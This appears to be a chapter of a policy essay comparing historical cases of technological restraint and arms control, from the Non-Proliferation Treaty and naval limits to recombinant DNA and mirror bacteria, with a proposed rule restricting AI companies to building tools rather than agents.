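The count for 2026 comes from a survey of the world's arsenals by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm (SIPRI, 2026). The survey lists the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals, provided that they negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to get nuclear weapons, and in return they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons. A similar treaty for AI would let the companies that already had agents keep them, while all others promised to build only tools.

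Several countries cheated or stayed out. Iraq belonged to the treaty but ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined, broke the rules, announced its withdrawal in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. South Africa, by contrast, dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991.

Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says that they abandoned most of them. Some were easy to abandon because governments had only considered them. The treaty wasn't the only reason states gave up their programmes. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and in the 1970s the United States used its position as protector to make South Korea and Taiwan stop their programmes. Kennedy was warning about what would happen if governments did nothing,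 so his numbers don't measure how much the treaty achieved by itself.

A bomb was of little use to some countries because they were under American protection. This shows that other governments can change how useful a weapon is to a country. The United States made a very powerful weapon not worth building for them by offering protection and threatening to withdraw it.

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review it. In May 2026, for the third review in a row, they failed to agree on a final document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran. By the last day, the draft's only statement on Iran was that it must "never" develop nuclear weapons, and even that was in dispute, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The draft also no longer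 called for the United States and Russia to negotiate a replacement for New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force.

### After New START

New START took effect in 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers (The Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026). Experts estimate that each country deploys about 1,700 warheads. That number can exceed the limit without a violation because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

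*No limits, no inspections* (Fox News, 2026) reports that Russia stopped allowing inspections and sharing data under New START in 2023, but that both Russia and the United States said they were still observing the treaty's limits. Russia proposed keeping the limits for another year after the treaty expired. President Trump refused, calling New START a bad deal that Russia was violating, and said he wanted a better one. American officials also objected that the treaty didn't include China or cover Russia's shorter-range weapons.

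New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Yet within days the US Navy had begun loading more missiles onto some submarines, according to Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026). Kommersant's *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III* reports that the US Air Force said it could put extra warheads on its 400 Minuteman III missiles if ordered. Each missile now carries one warhead but was designed for up to three, so fully loading them would add 800 warheads, more than half the total the treaty had allowed.

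When the six months ended, the two countries were not holding talks on a replacement, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). On 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each. Kang writes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China wants both countries to make large cuts before it accepts any limits.

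Arsenals were already growing before New START expired. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the world's armed forces had about 9,745 warheads available for use in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The total fell slightly, to 12,187, because it includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. In the mid-1980s the total was about 70,000.

A sceptic can point out that the superpowers had far more weapons than they needed, so even these huge cuts, to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, left neither defenceless. The limits still helped both countries, because each could plan for an enemy of known size. When one of them came to think that a third country mattered as much, a limit on only two countries was no longer enough for it. An AI agreement between the United States and China could become inadequate in the same way if a company in another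 country caught up.

### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large new fleets that they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It set a limit on the total weight of each country's biggest warships:

| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
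| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and, with a few exceptions, barred its signatories from building any for ten years. They scrapped dozens of ships, some half built. Japan had wanted 70% of the American battleship tonnage but settled for 60%, as American codebreakers knew it would from reading its telegrams. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific.

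The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. Governments told one another the size of each new ship, and foreign naval officers and newspapers could count them. Weight was harder to judge. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put in at Gibraltar for repairs, and the British discovered that it was well above the treaty's 10,000-ton limit for cruisers. Some Japanese cruisers also exceeded the limit.

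Navies also built more of what the treaty didn't limit. It set a maximum size for cruisers but allowed any number, so all five countries began building cruisers close to the maximum. The United States and Japan turned four of their unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, as the treaty permitted. Two of these carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. A limit on the computing power used to train AI could similarly push developers towards methods that get more out of each chip.

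A second treaty, in 1930, limited the smaller ships of the three largest navies. But Japanese naval officers increasingly resented having a smaller fleet than the Americans, and at the end of 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving. In 1937 it began building *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the old maximum size.

In 1922 most admirals still considered battleships the main measure of a navy's power, although aircraft carriers later proved more important. A sceptic who says that governments gave up an obsolete weapon is therefore making the mistake Maas describes. The countries limited ships they wanted because an unlimited race would have cost each of them a fortune and made none of them safer. The agreement lasted nearly fifteen years, until one country decided it would do better without it.

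### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. No army had yet used such lasers widely, but they were already practical. A Chinese company was offering one for sale that year, and the US Army was developing an anti-sensor laser that could also damage eyes. The Pentagon cancelled the Army's laser around the time of the ban.

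Armies kept nearly every other use of lasers that they wanted, including measuring distances, guiding bombs, disabling sensors and temporarily dazzling people. The protocol doesn't cover blindness as a side effect of a legitimate use. Whether a weapon is banned depends on what it is "specifically designed" to do, so the same beam might be legal in one device and illegal in another.

The protocol has held for three decades without inspectors or any other formal way of checking compliance. Pilots and soldiers have reported eye injuries from lasers since 1995, but there is no well-documented case of an army using a weapon the protocol bans on a large scale.

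The sceptic's case is strong for blinding lasers, because armies had plenty of other ways to put a soldier out of action. Smoke and fog weaken a laser, and goggles can block some kinds. But governments can reject a weapon that has some use if they decide it isn't worth the horror it would cause. The Red Cross had campaigned for years about what it would mean for thousands of young soldiers to come home blind. Because the lasers offered only a small advantage, the campaign was enough to change several governments' minds, including the American government's.

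### Autonomous weapons

Negotiators have discussed autonomous weapons under the same convention for more than a decade. These talks are the closest parallel to a tool-only rule because both concern whether a machine may choose and carry out an action itself.

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, the expert group's draft, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. A weapon can meet this description even if a person set the parameters for its targets, and even if it is used only to destroy objects.

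If an officer picks out five particular tanks in a column and sends drones to destroy them, the officer has chosen the targets. If the officer instead orders the drones to destroy any tank within ten square kilometres, the drones choose which tanks to attack, so they count as autonomous. The same distinction appears in a United Nations transcript of the talks, between a particular formation that people have identified and a general class of targets within which the machine chooses. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the group's chair presented a version early in 2026 that restored the word "identify" and, because some delegations feared that the word would make the definition too narrow, added the sentence about parameters.

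The draft also proposes "context appropriate human judgment and control" (quoted in Al-Monitor, 2026). Like the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor suggest for business agents, this could let a machine act within set boundaries without a person approving each step. The Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, but only to restrict the rest.

Armies have strong reasons to want autonomous weapons. If an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its operator, a drone that needs approval for each strike becomes useless, while an autonomous one can carry on. Ships already carry guns that can shoot down missiles automatically, because the crew may have only seconds to react. Activists say that drones that can attack independently have appeared in a few conflicts but aren't yet widespread, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI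 killer robots*.

It would be very difficult to check whether an army's drones wait for permission before striking. A drone that waits can look the same as one that doesn't, and the army could switch between the two by changing the software. Inspectors might be able to tell from a drone's records after a strike, if the army agreed to hand them over. No treaty specifically restricts drones that strike without permission yet, though the ordinary laws of war apply.

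In November 2026 the convention's members met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. About 100 countries supported negotiations, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Any of the convention's 128 members can block a decision. They agreed to two more years of work. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that an expert group will draft an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding.

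States banned blinding lasers in 1995 under the same convention and consensus rule. Relations between the major powers were much better then, which surely helped. But the weapons also differ in value. As the sceptic would predict, governments banned a laser they could easily do without but are holding on to autonomous weapons, which might win a battle. Ukraine is a partial exception. It depends heavily on drones in its war with Russia, yet LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists it among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. This may show that a state can want limits on a weapon it needs, although Ukraine gives up little by supporting a treaty while Russia is blocking it.

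Countries that want a ban could write their own treaty outside the convention, as others did for landmines and cluster bombs. When an earlier round of talks failed in 2021, diplomats warned that a ban would be of little use without the countries that make the weapons, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). Campaigners hoped that such a treaty would pressure other countries, as the landmine treaty had done. That precedent has weakened. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack and want mines to defend their borders.

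The Red Cross argues that waiting will make regulation harder. According to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*, Red Cross official Cordula Droege says it will be difficult "to put the genie back in the bottle". The ban on blinding lasers supports her point, since few armies had to give up weapons they were already using. By 2028, when the new talks are due to finish, many more armies may have built their plans around autonomous drones.

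## Research and products held back, and what the record shows

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after biologists met at Asilomar, California, to agree on limits for their own research. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts the convention, which states organised, with the meeting, which individual scientists organised. Scientists and companies have held back several other kinds of work since then, usually without a treaty. These cases resemble the choice facing an AI company more closely than arms control does, but only if a rival could have made money by going ahead.

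### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described her plan at a summer course, the instructor feared that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene. He insisted that she stop, and she gave up the experiment. In 1973 John Morrow, a student in the same laboratory, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to put frog genes into *E. coli* instead. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, argues that Morrow's success made people more worried about recombinant DNA and more aware that it could be profitable.

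In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg, the head of Mertz's laboratory, asked scientists to put off experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined genes from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. About 140 people, mostly biologists, then met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. The conference's summary statement let most work go ahead under one of four levels of precaution, depending on the risk. These ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind airlocks, changing clothes and showering. Scientists continued to put off work with genes from highly dangerous germs, genes for toxins, and batches of more than 10 litres that could make something harmful.

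The general pause had lasted seven months. Participants also planned to develop weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, which would let scientists do many of the same experiments with much less danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization's part in guidelines on both sides of the ocean. Because both sides had guidelines, a scientist would probably have gained little by moving abroad.

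Rivals did stand to profit, but few knew it yet. Stanford's licensing manager saw the commercial value in 1974, when he read a newspaper article about Morrow's experiment. Cohen and Boyer both signed Berg's letter, and that November, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on their methods. A colleague who asked Cohen about the patent at Asilomar recalled that Cohen refused to discuss it. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. The patents on his and Cohen's methods eventually earned Stanford and the University of California about $255 million.

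The rules came under strain once people saw that the research could make money. NIH's guidelines covered only government-funded research, so a private company could ignore them. In early 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that they discovered the breach on 4 February but went on working with the resulting bacteria, which they later destroyed. The university investigated only after a rumour began to spread.

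Scientists kept to the 1974 pause mainly because it restricted so little. It covered a few kinds of experiment for a few months, and they expected to carry on afterwards. Anyone who cheated would have risked their grants and reputation for a short head start. A tool-only rule would require companies to give up a product they already sell.

### Edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. The girls could pass the edits on to their children. Dr He had tried to make the girls resistant to HIV, which their father had. Another woman gave birth to a third edited child in 2019.

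Scientists had already tried to prevent this. *Trust in Science* (2017) compares the debate over gene editing with the one over recombinant DNA. In both, informal discussions led to a published call for a ban on certain uses, and then to a larger conference. But the ban was voluntary, and Dr He worked largely in secret.

A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, the scientist who created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. Dozens of other countries prohibit it. The United States has no outright ban, but since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to try it.

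Most couples also have little need for embryo editing, because doctors can test embryos and implant a healthy one. If both parents carry a single copy of the gene for a recessive disease, each embryo has a 75% chance of avoiding the disease. With five embryos, the chance that at least one is free of it is 99.9%. Editing would mainly help the rare couples who can't produce a healthy embryo. The market would be far larger if companies could edit embryos for height or intelligence, but those traits depend on thousands of genetic differences with tiny effects, and nobody knows how to edit so many safely.

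Some investors are funding research on embryo editing anyway. In 2025 a San Francisco company called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to find out whether it could edit embryos safely. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI was among its backers and that it had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Manhattan Genomics entered the field the same year. Both companies say they want to prevent disease. A few months earlier, three international bodies for gene and cell therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium. By the end of 2025, neither company had reported starting a pregnancy.

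A ban on edited babies has been fairly easy to keep because no company has lost customers to a rival that offers the editing. If one of the new companies began selling a popular service in a permissive country, other countries would face the kind of pressure AI developers face now.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like gloves. Natural proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA is right-handed. Chemists can make some of these molecules in the opposite form, and a few biologists hoped eventually to build a whole bacterium from these reversed molecules.

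In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, unless strong evidence emerged that it was safe. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror cells themselves, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up that work. The group thought building a mirror bacterium would take at least ten years.

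Scientists held conferences on the subject in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells. Scientists disagree about how early research towards them should stop. A mirror ribosome, for example, would make mirror proteins. Drug companies might want one because the body breaks down mirror proteins very slowly, so a medicine made from them could last longer. But a mirror ribosome would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

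Nobody is known to have made a mirror bacterium since the warning. Almost no rival would profit from making one, because chemists can already produce small mirror molecules without a living cell. The few people able to try would also be among the first in danger. Mirror life is therefore a good example of scientists stopping early, but a weak test of whether restraint holds up under competition.

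### Solar geoengineering

Tiny particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, as they do after a large volcanic eruption. Researchers at Harvard University wanted to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measure what happened. In 2021 they planned to test the balloon in northern Sweden without releasing any dust, but environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, objected. The test never took place, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

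AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, counts two attempts at such outdoor experiments since 2010, neither of which went ahead. Heninger argues that opponents have blocked the technology at an early stage, because countries won't use it until they know the risks are small, and they can't find out without experiments. Before 2006, climate scientists had a taboo against publishing papers about it. Then a prominent scientist broke the taboo, and the number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 by 2009.

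The possible benefits are large, but no seller can collect most of them. Heninger estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion a year after costs. A coastal city could build sea walls for the same money or less, and an oil company might lose customers if the public objected.

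Heninger didn't consider start-ups. Make Sunsets, an American company, had already released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022, and Mexico responded by announcing a ban. The company sells "cooling credits" to people who want to pay for more releases. Stardust, an Israeli-American company that hopes to sell its technology to governments, raised $60 million in October 2025. It had not yet said publicly what its particles were made of.

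Harvard's withdrawal left more of the practical work to people who answer to investors, though it didn't create a profitable market for these companies, and they might have raised the money anyway. Careful AI developers argue that if they held back from building agents, the work would likewise shift to their rivals, and they have better evidence that those rivals would find customers.

### What Maas and Grace collected

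These four cases are well known, which may make them unusual. Matthijs Maas describes a broader longlist of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, held it back or abandoned it after developing it. He includes decisions that people made alone or together, as well as restraint that outsiders imposed. He gives his own ratings of how strong the restraint was in each case and how far its lessons apply to advanced AI. The list is preliminary, and he says many cases need much more work.

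The causes vary widely, and only some of the people in the cases below were worried about danger. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas mentions weavers who went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for a long time because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. The Soviet Union cancelled an early computer network, and American car buyers lost interest in electric cars in the early twentieth century.

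Maas concludes that people have held back more often than pure self-interest would predict, but he doesn't offer this history as a plan for AI. He writes that restraint was easier when a technology needed long and uncertain effort before it made any money, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. These conditions apply to AI weakly or not at all.

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, distinguishes worthless technologies from valuable ones in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She lists about ten fields in which she thinks concern about safety or ethics has greatly slowed something useful. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concludes that economic pressure to develop technology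 is weaker than many people suppose.

Grace also argues that dangerous AI may be a worthless technology, however clever it is, because nobody gains by building a machine that would probably destroy its owner. This resembles Aguirre's argument that nobody can win a race to superintelligence. Both arguments have little force against builders who doubt the danger or only want a profitable agent.

Grace's colleagues chose their cases by a stricter definition. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that wouldn't directly affect them. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then picked promising ones to study. They have investigated three:

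| Technology | Estimated value given up | Who held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Climate scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Voters, protesters and regulators |
| Infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives | Ethics committees |

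The estimates come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, which also lists eleven plausible cases that the project has not investigated, including genetic engineering of humans.

In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa says he thinks social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them. He also thinks it helps to separate the people who judge safety from those who would profit. An ethics committee gets the blame if it approves a trial and a volunteer dies, but hardly any credit if the trial saves lives, so it tends to refuse.

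Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether companies were tempted to run faster vaccine trials. The trials could have saved many lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more by running them. Their potential gain might have been a hundredth of what society lost. Korzekwa expects AI companies to find it easier to profit from the value of what they make. His conclusions therefore show that regulation can stop something useful, but not that it can stop something as profitable as AI could be.

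### Two ways to count wrongly

Maas thinks his list of past cases of restraint may be too short, because weapons that nobody built leave few traces. A company that quietly drops a dangerous product may leave even fewer.

A count of technologies held back for safety can also be too high, because it is often hard to tell whether people abandoned a technology because it was dangerous or because it was useless. Maas's list includes Project West Ford, an American plan to bounce radio signals off a belt of copper needles in orbit. The United States launched the needles in 1963, and they worked. Astronomers had objected to the project, but communications satellites were soon doing the job better, so the United States lost almost nothing by giving it up. Counting it as restraint would exaggerate how much people will sacrifice for safety.

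No one can measure whether the two errors cancel out. Even if the useless technologies among Maas's 160 cases exactly offset the forgotten ones, the total wouldn't give a success rate, because Maas didn't set out to count the tempting and dangerous technologies that people went on to build. If there were 320 of those, people held back a third of the time, but if there were 16,000, they held back about 1% of the time.

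AI Impacts has the same problem, since its researchers looked specifically for temptations that someone resisted. Such a search can prove that restraint is possible and suggest how it works, but it can't show how likely restraint is for the next technology. Comparing successes with failures helps a little, and the weapons cases include several failures.

### Conditions that recur

Six conditions come up repeatedly in these cases and in the history of arms control. Restraint is easier if:

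- people expect to gain little by going ahead;
- everyone can tell what the rule forbids;
- others would notice a violation in time;
- few people or countries are able to break the rule;
- a safer substitute does most of the same work;
- those who break the rule face real penalties.

In the table, "yes" means that a condition favours restraint.

| Case | Small payoff | Clear line | Visible violation | Few capable actors | Safer substitute | Penalties | Result |
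|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Most work resumed after seven months |
| Heritable genome editing | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Three known births; companies preparing |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | No known attempt since 2024 |
| Full-scale geoengineering | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Nobody has tried it; companies preparing |
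| Biological weapons | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | The Soviet Union cheated throughout |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Treaty members stopped |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Nine nuclear states, fewer than feared |
| Battleships | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Limits lasted nearly 15 years |
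| Blinding lasers | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | No known large-scale use |
| Autonomous weapons | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | No treaty yet |
| **Tool-only rule for AI** | **No** | **No** | **No** | **Partly** | **Partly** | **No** | **No government has adopted one** |

Restraint seems to last when hardly anyone wants the forbidden thing, as with blinding lasers and mirror bacteria, or when countries want it but each can see what the others are building, as with battleships. In the first case, a vague rule with no inspectors can be enough. Neither condition held for biological weapons. The Soviet Union wanted them and could hide them, so it kept making them.

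This pattern is tentative because ten cases are too few to separate the effects of six conditions, and anyone who already knows how a case ended may score it to fit the outcome. The conditions also affect one another. For instance, recombinant DNA was less profitable in 1974 than in 1977 partly because few people had noticed what it could do.

### Scoring a tool-only rule

AI companies have a strong incentive to break a tool-only rule, because agents help them write code and build their next models. The financial returns also come quickly. A reader who commented on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* points out that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, whereas a nuclear power station takes much longer to pay off. Governments may therefore be less willing to restrict AI than they were to restrict nuclear power.

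A serious accident could reduce the benefit people expect. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of infecting volunteers still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors withheld treatment from men with syphilis. But he also says that Chernobyl was a good argument for better reactors, yet it persuaded much of the public to reject nuclear power altogether. An accident with an agent might likewise turn people against AI in general, including the tools a tool-only rule is meant to protect.

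The rule scores "no" on the clarity of the line because a chatbot becomes an agent when someone connects it to a short program. Genome editing has a much clearer boundary, since implanting an embryo is a single physical act. A rule for AI would also have to cover research. A commenter on *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations* compares this with drug development, where regulators supervise the process as well as the product, but warns that such a rule for AI might be hard to write. A law could forbid particular training methods instead, but developers use some of the same methods to make chatbots better at answering questions.

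A company that advertised an agent to the public would soon be caught, but one that used agents only inside its own laboratories, where they may be most valuable, would be harder to detect. Korzekwa doubts that an outsider could easily tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine, and an inspector would have even more trouble telling whether a finished model was acting or only answering. The score is "no" rather than "partly" because the violations that matter most would be the hardest to notice.

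The number of capable actors partly favors restraint. Only a handful of companies can train the best models, and they depend on a few chip suppliers, so governments could supervise them more easily than thousands of fertility clinics. However, anyone with suitable computers can turn a downloadable model into an agent. A rule could therefore slow the development of the most powerful new agents much more easily than it could remove ordinary ones.

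Tools can partly replace agents. They are a good substitute in weather forecasting and drug development, but a poor one in writing software. After Asilomar, scientists developed weakened bacteria that let them do largely the same experiments as before. The nearest equivalent for AI may be an agent with narrow permissions and a guardrail, but a strict tool-only rule would forbid even that.

The score for penalties is "no" because no major government currently punishes a company just for building an agent. The European Union can fine AI companies heavily, but for other failures. This is the easiest condition for governments to change, since they could pass a law. The law's effect would still depend on visibility, because even a fine of ten times the gain from cheating deters a company only if inspectors have at least a 10% chance of catching it.

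Prison sentences for executives might work better than fines, as they probably have for genome editing. But Dr He's experiments led to births that other scientists could hear about. Outsiders would not know about a program running in a private data centre unless an insider reported it or it harmed one of them.

These scores are closest to those for autonomous weapons. The comparison isn't exact, because most AI companies fear losing money rather than losing a war, as armies do, and governments have much more power over companies than over one another. If every leading developer were in one country, a national law could improve several of the scores.

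### Delay and renunciation

Nobody can show that a decision to give up a technology is permanent, because people can always change their minds. In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop thinking machines, a case Maas includes in his Verfassungsblog essay. The agency put the money into more practical computing. A count of abandoned technologies made in 2000 might have included this one, but by 2026 companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI.

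A rule meant to be permanent also has to survive every year. If it has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 90% chance of lasting two years, 60% of lasting ten and 8% of lasting fifty. Such a rule could fairly reliably delay a technology for two years, but it would be a very poor way to stop it permanently.

Rivals may also accept a delay more readily. At Asilomar, scientists agreed that work could resume with better containment and weaker bacteria, so nobody had to give up a career. A pause on general agents could have similar conditions, such as a guardrail that outside testers had failed to get past. Developers would then have a reason to work on the guardrail, but also to declare it finished too soon, so somebody with no stake in selling agents would have to decide when it was ready.

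What people do during a delay matters as much as its length. Korzekwa points out that blocking the use of a technology often slows its development too. American nuclear power stations stopped getting cheaper after about 1970, partly because companies built fewer of them and learned less. This made it easier to keep holding nuclear power back. A tool-only rule would slow development less, because income from tools would pay for better models, adding to the planning overhang that any later agent could use.
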